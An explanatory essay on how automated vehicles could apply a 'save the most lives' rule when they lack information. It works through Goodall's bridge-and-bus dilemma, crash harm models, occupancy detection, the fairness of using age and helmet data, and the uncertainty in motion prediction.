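# "Save the most lives" when a machine lacks the information to calculate it

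## What does "save the most lives" ask a machine to do?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an action is right depends only on its consequences. A past promise, or a right the action would violate, matters only to the extent that it affects what happens afterwards. The best-known version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, on which the right action is the one that produces the largest total balance of pleasure over pain for everyone. "Save the most lives" is a narrower rule of the same kind, under which only the number of deaths matters, not pleasure or pain.

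Engineers now build machines that must act within seconds when people may die, with no human ready to take over. Philosophers and engineers have examined one such machine in most detail, the automated vehicle, whose software does all the driving. Suppose such a vehicle is in a dilemma situation, where its software predicts a collision whatever the vehicle does. Few people would dispute that it should choose the collision that kills the fewest. To do so, it needs information about how many people are at risk, how badly each would be hurt, and what the other people on the road are about to do. It usually has incomplete information, meaning that it lacks some of the facts on which the outcome depends.

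The rule also combines several moral claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent, so a theorist can keep some and drop others. "Save the most lives" drops the claim about pleasure and keeps most of the rest, several of which add to what a machine must do. Everyone affected counts, including the passenger, the people in the other vehicle and the cyclist behind it. Everyone counts equally, so the vehicle may not favour its own passenger. An action is right only if no other available action would have done better, so a vehicle that has found one tolerable way to crash must still compare it with all the others.

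Then there is the matter of timing. Classic utilitarians judge an action by what actually happens, and a vehicle has to choose before anything has happened. All it can use are predictions, so the engineering version of the rule replaces the number of deaths with the expected number: the deaths in each possible outcome, multiplied by the probability of that outcome and then added up. (Some consequentialists hold that expected consequences are the right standard anyway.)

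### From sensors to steering

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, describes how its vehicles make decisions. The company first maps an area in detail, down to kerbs and crosswalks. On the road, the software combines this map with data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, to identify nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. It predicts many possible paths for them, then plans its own vehicle's trajectory and speed.

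For most of the past two decades, engineers built these steps as separate modules in a chain. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes a perception module that estimates where everything is and how fast it is moving, a prediction module that forecasts the next several seconds, a planning module that chooses a trajectory, and a control layer that turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In such a vehicle, "save the most lives" would be a planning rule, and the planner could apply it using only the information supplied by the earlier modules.

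By 2025 many developers had moved towards end-to-end learning, in which a single neural network takes in sensor data and outputs steering and acceleration. Tesla did this in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, discarding thousands of lines of hand-written code. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a mixed approach in which learned models propose trajectories and a separate onboard layer checks them. That layer tests each trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

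The change of design affects who makes the decision in a crash. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, pointed out that a human driver can decide how to crash during the crash, whereas an automated vehicle follows logic that a programmer wrote months or years before. This description fits hand-written code best, because with a learned driver nobody has to write down what to do when a bus crosses the centre line.

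The designers still decide most of it in advance. In the two-stage training that Nebot and Berrio Perez describe, developers first choose the human driving that the network will imitate, then choose reward signals that push it towards safer behaviour in rare situations, many of them simulated. Waymo also trains its driver in simulation with rewards and penalties, and puts an improved version on the road only after it has passed the company's safety checks. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, notes that such systems are still structured, with training objectives and internal representations that serve the final driving behaviour.

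At the moment of the crash, the vehicle works out where everything is and what might happen next, but its designers have largely decided beforehand what makes one crash preferable to another. Their choices may be harder to understand than those of Goodall's programmer would have been. Waymo objects to pure end-to-end systems because people find it hard to see how they reach decisions.

Designers do not necessarily settle it in terms of lives either. Nebot and Berrio Perez list collision avoidance, correct yielding, stability, legality and minimal intervention among the outcomes that training rewards. Their list does not include the number of people in danger. "Save the most lives" is best read as a standard that people propose for these vehicles, not as a description of their software.

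### A bus on a bridge

Better software will not remove every dilemma. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2014) notes that a car travelling at 100 km/h needs three seconds to stop and a loaded lorry needs eight. In ordinary traffic, nobody can predict the movements of every nearby vehicle over that long. A vehicle can also face a crash without having misjudged anything, for example when it is standing at a red light with cars on every side and a distracted lorry driver comes up from behind.

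Goodall's main example adapts one by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who in 2012 asked readers of the New Yorker to imagine a car on a bridge, travelling at fifty miles an hour, when a school bus with forty children aboard crosses its path. (FlowingData's *Machines and built-in morality* (2012) reproduces the passage.) Goodall left out the number of passengers and spelled out three options. An automated vehicle is on a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus suddenly veers into its lane. The vehicle can:

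- A. Veer left and off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash involving only itself.
- B. Hit the bus head-on, a moderate crash between two vehicles.
- C. Try to squeeze past the bus on the right. If the bus corrects back towards its own lane there is no crash, but Goodall treats this as improbable, given how far the bus has drifted. If it does not correct, the two vehicles collide with only a small overlap, and a crash of that kind carries a greater risk of injury than the full frontal one in B.

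The vehicle can only predict these outcomes, so it has to weigh each of them by how likely it is. Goodall gives a function for scoring a trajectory, which in its most primitive form is

f(X) = Σ s(x) · P(x | X), summed over every outcome x in X

Here X stands for one trajectory and the set of outcomes it could lead to, and x is one of those outcomes. The term s(x) is the severity of x as a number, and P(x | X) is the probability that x happens if the vehicle takes that trajectory. The sum is the trajectory's expected harm. The vehicle calculates this sum for A, B and C and chooses the trajectory with the lowest.

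Severity in Goodall's formula covers property damage, injury and death. He considers putting these on one scale the hardest part morally, and working out the options, outcomes and probabilities the hardest part technically. "Save the most lives" settles the moral part by making s(x) the number of people who die in x, so a broken spine counts as zero. The rule can still be unfair. In Goodall's example, a vehicle that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, because he is more likely to survive.

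The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the calculation. Suppose the vehicle carries one passenger, the bus carries n people, and the bus corrects in time with probability q. Leaving the bridge kills the passenger with probability 0.9 and harms nobody else. The head-on crash kills the passenger with probability 0.3 and each person on the bus with probability 0.02. If the vehicle tries to squeeze past and the bus does not correct, these probabilities rise to 0.6 and 0.03.

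| Trajectory | Expected deaths (invented numbers) | With n = 10 and q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| A. Leave the bridge | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| B. Hit the bus head-on | 0.3 + 0.02n | 0.5 |
| C. Squeeze past on the right | (1 − q)(0.6 + 0.03n) | 0.72 |

Option C takes the most steps to calculate. With probability 0.2 the bus corrects and nobody dies. With probability 0.8 it does not, and the expected deaths are then 0.6 for the passenger plus 10 × 0.03 for the people on the bus, or 0.9 in total. So f(C) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Because expected values add, the expected number of deaths is the sum of each person's probability of dying, even if the deaths are linked, as they would be in a crash. The calculation therefore doesn't need to go through all 2,048 combinations of dead and survivors among the eleven people.

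Option B has the lowest score, so under the rule the vehicle should hit the bus head-on. The score of 0.5 is an average, meaning one death for every two crashes over many identical crashes. The example supplies n and q, but a real vehicle would have to find them out or guess. A higher chance that the bus would correct its course would favour C. With Marcus's forty children on board, B rises to 1.1 and C to 1.44, so under the rule the vehicle should drive its passenger off the bridge. Goodall asks what follows if the bus has no passengers, or one, two or three, and whether it matters that they are children.

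### Surveys that supplied the death toll

The best-known research on what the public wants from automated vehicles also gave participants these numbers. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys run between June and November 2015, each with 182 to 451 US residents recruited through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. In the first survey, 76% thought it more moral for a vehicle to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. Average approval of the sacrifice was only 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number saved.

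The same people were reluctant to buy such a vehicle. When participants in the third survey imagined riding with a family member, their median likelihood of buying was 50 out of 100 for a vehicle that protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without government regulation requiring vehicles to minimise casualties and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues called this a social dilemma because people approved of these vehicles mainly for others to ride in.

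*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) put similar choices to far more people. Its website opened in June 2016 and presented dilemmas in sessions of thirteen. In each dilemma, an automated vehicle had to kill one of two groups of one to five characters, and visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one, the vehicle's brakes have failed, and it can either stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors that varied, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones.

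These findings reflect opinions from before most people had any experience of driverless vehicles, and Awad and colleagues expected that preferences might change once real people had died. The visitors to their site had also chosen to take part. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) argued that the apparent wish to treat some lives as worth more than others came from the site's "trolley-type" design, which copies a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

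The format also meant that every respondent knew exactly who would die under each choice, a limitation that neither a better sample nor a newer survey of the same kind would fix. In terms of Goodall's formula, each trajectory had one outcome with a probability of 1, so f(X) was a body count respondents could read off the screen. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that their scenarios contained no uncertainty about outcomes, and that a discussion of real algorithms would have to deal with expected risk. Awad and colleagues assumed 100% certainty about both who the characters were and who would die. They called these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but kept them because the project would otherwise have been unmanageable.

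The 76% and the 39.61 million decisions are therefore evidence of what people want from a vehicle that already knows how many people each option would kill. Before either team collected any answers, Goodall called the trolley problem fairly straightforward compared with the problem a vehicle faces, because the trolley problem involves one decision with known consequences for each alternative, while a vehicle may be uncertain even about its surroundings.

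## Which facts does the calculation need, and which can a vehicle obtain?

The people who answered those surveys were told how many people would die, but a vehicle has to estimate that number from the physics of the collision, the people exposed to it, and what happens after the first impact. Its sensors provide some of these facts much better than others.

| Fact | For itself and its passengers, the vehicle | For everyone else, the vehicle |
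|---|---|---|
| Speed and angle of impact | measures them | measures them now, predicts them for the impact |
| Mass | has a close figure | estimates it from the type of vehicle |
| Number of people | can find out | sees people on foot or on two wheels, mostly misses people inside vehicles |
| Seat belts | can find out | misses them |
| Helmets | does not need them | may see them |
| Age and sex | may estimate them | may estimate them for people in view |
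| Health | misses it | misses it |
| Events after the first impact | predicts them roughly, if at all | predicts them roughly, if at all |

### A car meets a bus

A harm model is a formula that estimates how badly a given collision would injure a person. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, built one simple enough for a vehicle to run while it drives. The first step is physics. When road users A and B collide, A's velocity changes by

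Δv_A = m_B/(m_A + m_B) · √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions of travel. The square root is the speed of one relative to the other. The fraction in front divides that speed between them by mass, so the lighter party takes more of it.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 15 m/s (54 km/h) collides head-on with a 12,000 kg bus at 10 m/s. The angle is 180 degrees and its cosine is −1, so the square root is √(225 + 100 + 300), or 25 m/s. The car's share of that is 12,000/13,500, or about 22 m/s, and the bus's share is 1,500/13,500, or about 2.8 m/s.

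The formula assumes that the two vehicles lock together. By conservation of momentum, the wreck then moves at about 7.2 m/s in the bus's direction. The bus has slowed only from 10 m/s to 7.2 m/s, while the car has gone from 15 m/s forwards to 7.2 m/s backwards.

Speed and angle are the inputs a vehicle can get most reliably. Radar measures how fast an object is approaching, and cameras and lidar track where it is and which way it points. But the formula needs the values at the moment of impact, and both vehicles may brake or swerve before then, so even these inputs are partly predictions.

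A vehicle's speed can change what it hits. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a vehicle that must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. One of their settings protects the pedestrian unless the vehicle's passengers would face a severe risk, which for a frontal crash means a change of velocity above 7.78 m/s. At 15 m/s, hitting the wall would exceed that limit, so the vehicle hits the pedestrian. At 7.5 m/s, hitting the wall would change the vehicle's velocity by only 6.07 m/s, so it hits the wall.

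Mass is harder, because a vehicle cannot weigh the one coming towards it. It can recognise a bus or a small car and assume a typical figure. Against a bus, a rough figure will do. Forty passengers of 70 kg each would add 2,800 kg, and the car's change of velocity would rise only from 22.2 to 22.7 m/s. (So the number of people aboard, which matters so much to the rule, barely affects the physics of the car's crash.)

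Small differences in mass matter more when two similar cars collide. Goodall quotes the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, who found that when one driver is alone and the other has a passenger, the lone driver is 14% more likely to die, because the passenger makes the other car heavier. A 75 kg passenger adds 5% to the mass of a 1,500 kg car. If a difference that small goes with a 14% difference in the risk of death, using a typical weight for a "small car" gives only a rough estimate of that risk.

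### From a change of velocity to an injury

The second step of the harm model turns Δv into a probability of injury:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

H is the chance that a person suffers a MAIS3+ injury, meaning that their worst injury is graded 3 or higher on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, which runs from 0 to 6. The coefficient c₁ sets how fast the chance rises with Δv, c_area adjusts the chance for the part of the vehicle that takes the impact, and c₀ sets where the rise begins. H follows a logistic curve, which stays near zero for gentle impacts, climbs steeply and then levels off just below 1. Geisslinger and colleagues estimated the coefficients from a US government sample of crash reports, with one curve for people in vehicles and another for pedestrians and cyclists.

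Evans and colleagues collected estimates from earlier studies of the Δv at which the chance of a MAIS3+ injury is about 10%. For people in vehicles, these are 7.78 m/s for an impact from the front, 10.56 m/s from behind and 5.56 m/s from the driver's side. The car's 22 m/s is nearly three times the frontal figure, and the bus's 2.8 m/s is far below it. So it was reasonable, in the invented numbers for the bridge, to give each person on the bus a much smaller chance of dying than the passenger in the car.

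The studies behind those values covered only people aged 16 to 55 who were wearing seat belts in the front seats of vehicles that did not roll over. They did not cover a child in the back seat or a bus passenger standing in the aisle.

Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately left age, gender, quality of life and property damage out of their model. They also refused to say whether death is worse than an injury that disables someone for life. "Save the most lives" requires the probability of death, but a curve for MAIS3+ does not distinguish a badly broken leg from a fatal head injury. A designer who wanted to use their model for this rule would have to fit a separate curve for deaths.

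Other omissions are just missing information. The model has no term for seat belts or posture. It also gives one value of H for each road user, and it counts a bus as one road user whether the bus carries one person or forty.

Better crash records would improve harm estimates only up to a point. Evans and colleagues wanted an injury curve for each vehicle type and direction of impact, but they used a straight-line approximation because open crash databases do not record impact speed and often omit vehicle type. They accept that harm estimates will stay approximate as long as a vehicle lacks facts such as its occupants' posture and the structural strength of the vehicles involved.

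### What happens next

A crash often has a second stage. The height of a car's bonnet affects where the car first strikes a pedestrian, and a pedestrian thrown onto the bonnet then falls to the road. A car that bounces off a bus may end up in front of a lorry. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) judged 64 crashes of driverless Waymo vehicles between 2021 and 2024 serious enough that a reasonable person would or might have called the police. Nine of these crashes involved three or more vehicles.

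Evans and colleagues' simulation stops at the first collision. They argue that a vehicle should ideally consider whether its response to one dilemma will create another, but doubt that it must look much beyond the immediate future, particularly if the extra calculation makes it react too slowly. This is a sensible engineering compromise, but it leaves later deaths out of the toll. In the bridge example, option A has an expected toll of 0.9 only because the example assumes that leaving the bridge harms nobody else, whereas a real bridge might have a footpath underneath.

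### How many people are on the bus?

In the bridge example, hitting the bus head-on means 0.3 + 0.02n expected deaths, where n is the number of people on the bus, and driving off the bridge means 0.9. Squeezing past is never the best option, given the one-in-five chance that the bus corrects its course. The rule therefore requires the vehicle to hit the bus if the bus carries fewer than 30 people, and to drive its own passenger off the bridge if the bus carries more than 30. The choice depends on n, which the vehicle cannot see.

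The average of n would be enough for the calculation, because expected deaths rise linearly with n. If the bus is as likely to carry 1 person as 49, the average is 25 and the vehicle should hit the bus under the rule. But when 49 people are aboard, that choice results in 1.28 expected deaths instead of 0.9.

Even an exact count would not be enough, because the threshold also depends on each bus occupant's risk. The threshold of 30 is the passenger's extra risk from leaving the bridge, 0.9 − 0.3, divided by each occupant's risk, 0.02. It would be 60 if each occupant's risk were 0.01, and 20 if it were 0.03. A vehicle that had counted forty children, but could only estimate each child's risk as between 0.01 and 0.03, could not determine which way to steer.

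The number of people in an ordinary car is easier to guess. In *Predicting and Explaining Traffic Crash Severity Through Crash Feature Selection*, Castellani, Papadovasilakis and colleagues (2025) compiled police reports on 2.3 million vehicles that crashed in Ohio between 2017 and 2022, and found an average of 1.35 people per vehicle. Since they kept only vehicles with a driver, at least 65% must have carried the driver alone. Software that assumed one person in every car would be right most of the time. An average would be of little use for a bus, which may be nearly empty or full.

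Machines can count people inside moving vehicles under favourable conditions. A toll road in Riverside County, California, gives a discount to cars with at least three people aboard and checks the number automatically. According to 91 Express Lanes' *Occupancy Detection System*, the equipment detects people in the front and back seats even through dark tinted windows. Kapsch TrafficCom, the contractor that installed the system, says in *HOV Lane Compliance at Scale* that it started in August 2025 and uses infrared lights, cameras and lidar on gantries over the road. When the software's confidence in a count is low, a trained reviewer looks at the images, and if those are too poor, the system records the vehicle as undetectable. Drivers can dispute the count.

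A vehicle on a bridge has no reviewer to ask and cannot record the bus as undetectable and move on. The toll system also has the easier task of detecting whether a car holds three people, from a fixed position chosen for the purpose. Even so, the most accurate such system in a San Francisco Bay Area road trial was right 88% of the time, according to an undated article in the trade magazine Traffic Technology Today that reads like an endorsement of the winner.

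Sometimes a count of a vehicle's occupants exists, but an oncoming automated car doesn't receive it. In a pilot on Miami's automated Metromover trains, *Vehicle occupancy estimation in Automated Guideway Transit via deep learning* (2025) estimated the number of people aboard from the signals that phones send out when they search for Wi-Fi. The estimates were meant to help the transit agency plan its service and tell riders how crowded a vehicle is.

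### Vehicles with nobody inside

Driverless vehicles make it harder to guess how many people are in a car, because there may be nobody in it. Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, found that 31 of the 64 driverless Waymo vehicles they studied, or 48%, were empty when they crashed. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, included other operators and found nobody aboard in 87 of 167 driverless crashes, or 52%. When a human supervisor was responsible for the vehicle, the figure was 2.9%.

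The two results agree, but they are not independent, because both come from the crash reports that operators must file with the US road safety agency. The form has no question about occupancy, so the researchers used the seat belt question, which offers "no passenger in vehicle" as an answer. The figures also cover only crashes, so they don't show what share of the driverless cars in traffic at a given moment is empty.

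Still, they are enough to make a guess based on ordinary cars unreliable. Another driver sees an empty driver's seat and usually can't tell whether anyone is in the back. If a vehicle has to hit either a driverless taxi or another car, the taxi may be empty or may be carrying a family of four.

In Jang's data, 13.8% of crashes with an empty automated vehicle injured someone, compared with 43.8% when the vehicle had people inside. An empty car can therefore still injure the people it hits. Occupancy may not explain the whole difference, because an occupied vehicle is on a paid trip, which may differ in route, time and speed from a trip to collect the next customer.

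The vehicle can find out about its own passengers much more easily. Operators could answer the seat-belt question in almost every report Jang studied, and in Teoh and colleagues' data, five of the 33 occupied Waymo vehicles had someone unbelted. On the bridge, knowing the number of passengers can remove the dilemma. If the automated vehicle is empty, driving off the bridge kills nobody, so it is the right choice under the rule however many people the bus carries. If the vehicle has two passengers instead of one, the threshold doubles from 30 people on the bus to 60, and Marcus's forty children are no longer enough to justify driving off.

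### Age, health and seat belts

Castellani and colleagues also searched their crash reports for the facts that best predict whether someone in a vehicle will die or be seriously injured, and ended up with 17. Nine of these concern the people inside: how many there are, three measures of their age, whether they wore seat belts, and whether the driver was distracted, drunk, on drugs or otherwise unfit. A police officer can record these facts at the roadside after a crash, but a vehicle approaching at speed would miss nearly all of them.

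Even with all 17 facts, the model correctly ranked a pair of vehicles, one with a severe outcome and one without, only about 85% of the time. A planner without the officer's form would probably do worse.

Two of the strongest predictors in these results, the type of place and the speed limit, can be read from a vehicle's map, but they cannot help it choose between options in a dilemma. Castellani and colleagues compared crashes all over Ohio, whereas the vehicle compares possible crashes at the same spot, where the place and the speed limit are the same for every option. The options differ in the speed and type of collision, which the vehicle can estimate, and in the people involved, about whom it has little information.

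Some facts about people are visible. Evans and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a vehicle's software could detect height, age, gender and whether a cyclist wears a helmet. They did not test this, and their simulation assumed that the vehicle observed every road user's position perfectly. A vehicle could plausibly recognise a helmet in good light, but estimating the age of someone behind a windscreen is much harder, and no camera can show that a driver takes blood thinners.

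### Should the vehicle aim for the helmet?

Even if a vehicle could obtain these personal facts, many people would not want it to use them. The standard example is Goodall's vehicle, which hits a motorcyclist with a helmet rather than one without because the helmeted rider is more likely to survive. By the same logic, it would hit the car with the better safety rating. Goodall objects that this singles out people who paid for safety.

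The same problem arises with characteristics that nobody chooses, such as sex and age. Goodall cites Leonard Evans's analysis of US fatal crashes, which compared the drivers in collisions between similar cars. A woman was 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age. A 70-year-old was three times as likely to die as a 20-year-old, and a drunk driver twice as likely as a sober one. These figures predate 2014 and reflect the cars of that time. Other things being equal, a vehicle that used them to save lives would steer towards the man, the 20-year-old and the sober driver.

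The argument for using such facts is that ignoring them leads to more deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a vehicle must hit one of two identical cars, and that the impact would kill a 20-year-old driver with probability 0.1 and a 70-year-old with probability 0.3. A vehicle that ignores age can do no better than choose at random, which gives 0.2 expected deaths. A vehicle that takes age into account always hits the younger driver's car, which gives 0.1. This does not treat the older driver's life as worth more. Evans and colleagues similarly note that age can strengthen a person's claim to protection because older people are more likely to be injured or killed in a collision.

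That differs from the Moral Machine visitors' preference for sparing the young, which concerned deaths that were certain. When outcomes are only probable, saving the most lives means protecting the old, because they are more likely to die if hit, whereas the visitors' preference would still protect the young. Estimating age with a camera would not settle which rule the vehicle should follow.

Opponents can reply that a group average is weak evidence about the person in the other car. Some women are sturdier than most men, and a vehicle that applies the 28% to all women penalises individual men for a statistical fact. To use such facts, a vehicle would also have to scan the faces of the people around it, which Goodall expects many to find disturbing. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by age, gender or physical or mental constitution.

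Evans and colleagues also argue that if vehicles aim for riders with helmets, riders have a reason to stop wearing them, and more will die in ordinary crashes. On this argument, only outcomes matter, but the vehicle has counted too few of them. The incentive is weak, however. If a crash kills a rider with probability 0.3 with a helmet and 0.5 without, and one motorcycle crash in 10,000 involves a vehicle choosing between two riders, then riding without a helmet adds 0.2 to the risk of death in practically every crash and helps in only one in 10,000, so no sensible rider would do it for that reason.

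People do not always respond sensibly, though, and one widely reported death might affect them more than the arithmetic suggests. On the same numbers, aiming for the rider with a helmet saves 0.1 more lives per 10,000 crashes than a coin toss would. If just one rider in 20,000 stopped wearing a helmet in response, the extra deaths would cancel that gain.

Fairness seems the stronger objection, but it does not favour the helmeted rider either. Evans and colleagues point out that a vehicle that deliberately spares the helmeted rider and hits the one without a helmet appears to punish people for breaking a safety law. They suggest it might be wise to leave helmets out of the decision.

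It is hard to write a rule that excludes only the objectionable facts. Geisslinger and colleagues exclude personal characteristics but distinguish pedestrians and cyclists from people in vehicles, which Evans and colleagues think even the strict German wording would permit. Geisslinger's formula also uses mass, so it treats a heavier car as less vulnerable and a collision with it as less harmful to the people inside. Goodall objected to targeting safer vehicles for the same reason he objected to targeting people who wear helmets. A designer who excludes helmet use because the wearer paid for protection therefore has to explain why the calculation still includes the car's mass.

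## How do the intentions of other road users complicate the calculation?

Even if the vehicle on the bridge knew that ten people were on the bus and how badly each possible impact would hurt them, it could not score option C, squeezing past on the right, because the outcome depends on whether the bus driver steers back in time. Goodall gave no probability for that, so the earlier calculation used an invented value, q = 0.2.

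If q is unknown, C results in (1 − q)(0.6 + 0.03n) expected deaths, where n is the number of people on the bus. On the same invented numbers, C becomes the best option at these values of q:

| People on the bus | Best alternative to C | Expected deaths in that alternative | C is best once q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit the bus head-on | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| 10 | Hit the bus head-on | 0.5 | 0.44 |
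| 30 | Either of the others | 0.9 | 0.40 |
| 40 | Leave the bridge | 0.9 | 0.50 |

With ten people on the bus, the vehicle should hit the bus head-on if it estimates q at 0.4 but squeeze past if it estimates q at 0.5. The crash and the people in it are the same in both cases, so the decision changes only because the vehicle's guess about the bus driver does.

The threshold stays between 0.40 and 0.50 for any number of people from 1 to 40. If q were known to be above 0.50, the vehicle could squeeze past without counting anyone, and if q were known to be below 0.40, it could rule C out. For this option, the driver's next move matters more than the number of people, which the vehicle cannot determine.

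That move depends on why the bus swerved. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the driver has fainted, in which case the bus will not correct. Otherwise the driver is distracted and will correct in time with probability 0.9. Then q is 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.45, which is just enough for C. If the probability of a faint were 0.6, q would be 0.36 and the vehicle should hit the bus head-on.

The estimate also changes from moment to moment. Roff (2018) pointed out in *The folly of trolleys* that an automated vehicle makes a sequence of decisions rather than a single choice. She expected engineers to use a model called a partially observed Markov decision process. In this model, the vehicle cannot fully observe the state of the world, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates those probabilities with every observation, and uses them to choose its next action.

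On the bridge, the hidden state is whether the bus driver is distracted or has fainted. Suppose two-thirds of the distracted drivers who correct in time do so within the first half-second. If half a second passes and the bus has not moved back, a faint becomes more likely, and q falls from 0.45 to about 0.21. The vehicle should now choose the head-on crash. Waiting has improved its estimate, but at fifty miles an hour it has also used up 11 metres of road.

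### Six possible paths

Prediction software in current research forecasts movement without information about the reasons behind it. It uses a map and the recent tracks of everyone nearby to produce a few possible paths for each road user, each with a confidence score.

*Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) describes one such design. A neural network encodes the map and the tracks, and a decoder then generates six paths. The decoder uses the earlier paths when generating each new one, so that the six do not all repeat the most likely future. For a car nearing a junction, they might include driving straight on, braking and turning left. During training, the software compares the six paths with the one the car actually took. It picks the first generated path that comes close enough, moves it closer to the actual path and raises its score.

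Researchers measure accuracy on recorded drives, mainly by the distance between the end of the predicted path and where the road user actually was. A prediction is a "miss" if none of its six paths ends close enough. *HiMAP* (2026) gives the limit as 2 metres for Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded drives. *PanguMotion* (Ren, Li and Song, 2026) uses the same collection and also measures the accuracy of the single path that its software rated most probable.

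| Source and data | What the software predicted | Error at the end of the path | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mode-as-Sequence*, Waymo data | One road user, best of six paths | 1.08 m | 12.4% |
| *Mode-as-Sequence*, Waymo data | Interacting road users together, best of six | 1.69 m | 37.8% |
| *Mode-as-Sequence*, Argoverse 2 | One road user, best of six | 1.26 m | 14% |
| Ren and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | One road user, best of six | 1.31 m | not given |
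| Ren and colleagues, Argoverse 2 | One road user, most probable path | 4.05 m | not given |

The "best of six" measure makes the software look more accurate than it would be on the road, because the researchers pick the closest path after seeing what happened, which a vehicle cannot do. If the vehicle relies on the most probable path, the error after six seconds is 4.05 metres, more than the width of a typical traffic lane. The Waymo errors are averages over predictions 3, 5 and 8 seconds ahead, by the convention that *Enhanced Motion Forecasting with Plug-and-Play Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes, so they are not the errors a vehicle would face at the end of the forecast.

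A planner can guard against a wrong guess by considering all six paths, but this takes time. In tests of *Mode-as-Sequence*, generating six paths took 143 milliseconds, while three took 86. Using three paths instead of six raised the miss rate on the Waymo validation data from 12.1% to 19.7%. Even so, many commercial systems pass no more than three paths to the planner, according to the paper.

The software misses about three times as often when it has to predict the movements of interacting road users together. Whether one car can merge may depend on whether another yields, so a forecast that gets each car roughly right may still combine two movements that could never happen together. Predicting each road user separately and then combining the predictions does not help much, because six paths for each of five road users make 7,776 combinations, many of which include collisions that the drivers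 would avoid.

The bridge calculation also needs a probability for each outcome, and a confidence score is not quite a probability. In *Mode-as-Sequence*, the software computes each score separately as a number between 0 and 1, so the six need not add up to 1. Training raises the score of the matching path and lowers the others, which teaches the software to rank the paths. A planner could rescale the scores to add up to 1, but even if the ranking is good, q could still come out as 0.3 when the true figure is 0.5.

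A predicted probability is hard to check because each recorded scene shows only one outcome. If the software gives a turn a probability of 0.2 and the car turns, that does not prove the software wrong. Researchers would have to collect many cases with the same predicted probability and see whether about a fifth of the cars turned. They can do this for left turns at junctions, but they have few recordings of buses swerving into oncoming traffic on bridges.

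Tracks and maps also leave out much of what a human driver would want to know. A pedestrian who has seen the vehicle and one who hasn't may walk towards the kerb at the same speed. A driver may hold his course because he has fallen asleep, or because he expects everyone else to get out of the way.

### Predicting someone who is predicting you

The vehicle on the bridge could also swerve into the lane the bus has just left, an option Goodall does not list. If the bus keeps drifting, the two pass safely, but if the bus driver corrects, they meet head-on. The bus driver faces the same problem and may decide whether to correct based on what the vehicle does, so q depends partly on the vehicle's own choice. Goodall's formula allows for this because it uses the probability of each outcome given the vehicle's trajectory, but it doesn't provide a way to find that probability.

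Recorded drives cannot show how other road users would react to the vehicle. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a simulator in which the vehicle carries out the first step of its plan, observes the result and plans again, while everyone else follows their recorded paths. If the vehicle cuts in front of a car, that car does not react. Such a test can therefore count collisions that a real driver would have braked to avoid, and it can leave gaps open that a real driver would have closed.

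Game theory can describe the mutual guessing as a game of incomplete information, in which each party's best action depends on what the other does, and at least one party lacks a fact about the other that affects the choice. Suppose a vehicle approaches a pedestrian at the kerb. The vehicle can brake or keep going, and the pedestrian can wait or cross. An attentive pedestrian chooses the better option, while a distracted one crosses regardless, and the vehicle cannot determine which kind it is approaching.

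The harm values in the table are invented. A short delay counts as 1 for the person delayed, and hitting the pedestrian counts as 1,000. The vehicle follows a consequentialist rule, so it minimises the total harm to everyone, while the pedestrian considers only the harm to themselves.

| | Pedestrian waits | Pedestrian crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle brakes | total 2, pedestrian 1 | total 1, pedestrian 0 |
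| Vehicle keeps going | total 1, pedestrian 1 | total 1,000, pedestrian 1,000 |

If the pedestrian is certain to be paying attention, there are two stable arrangements, meaning that neither party would gain by changing its action alone. Either the vehicle keeps going and the pedestrian waits, or the vehicle brakes and the pedestrian crosses. The two are equally good overall, so choosing the best overall outcome does not settle who goes first. Both parties have to expect the same arrangement, and one purpose of right-of-way rules is to make sure they do.

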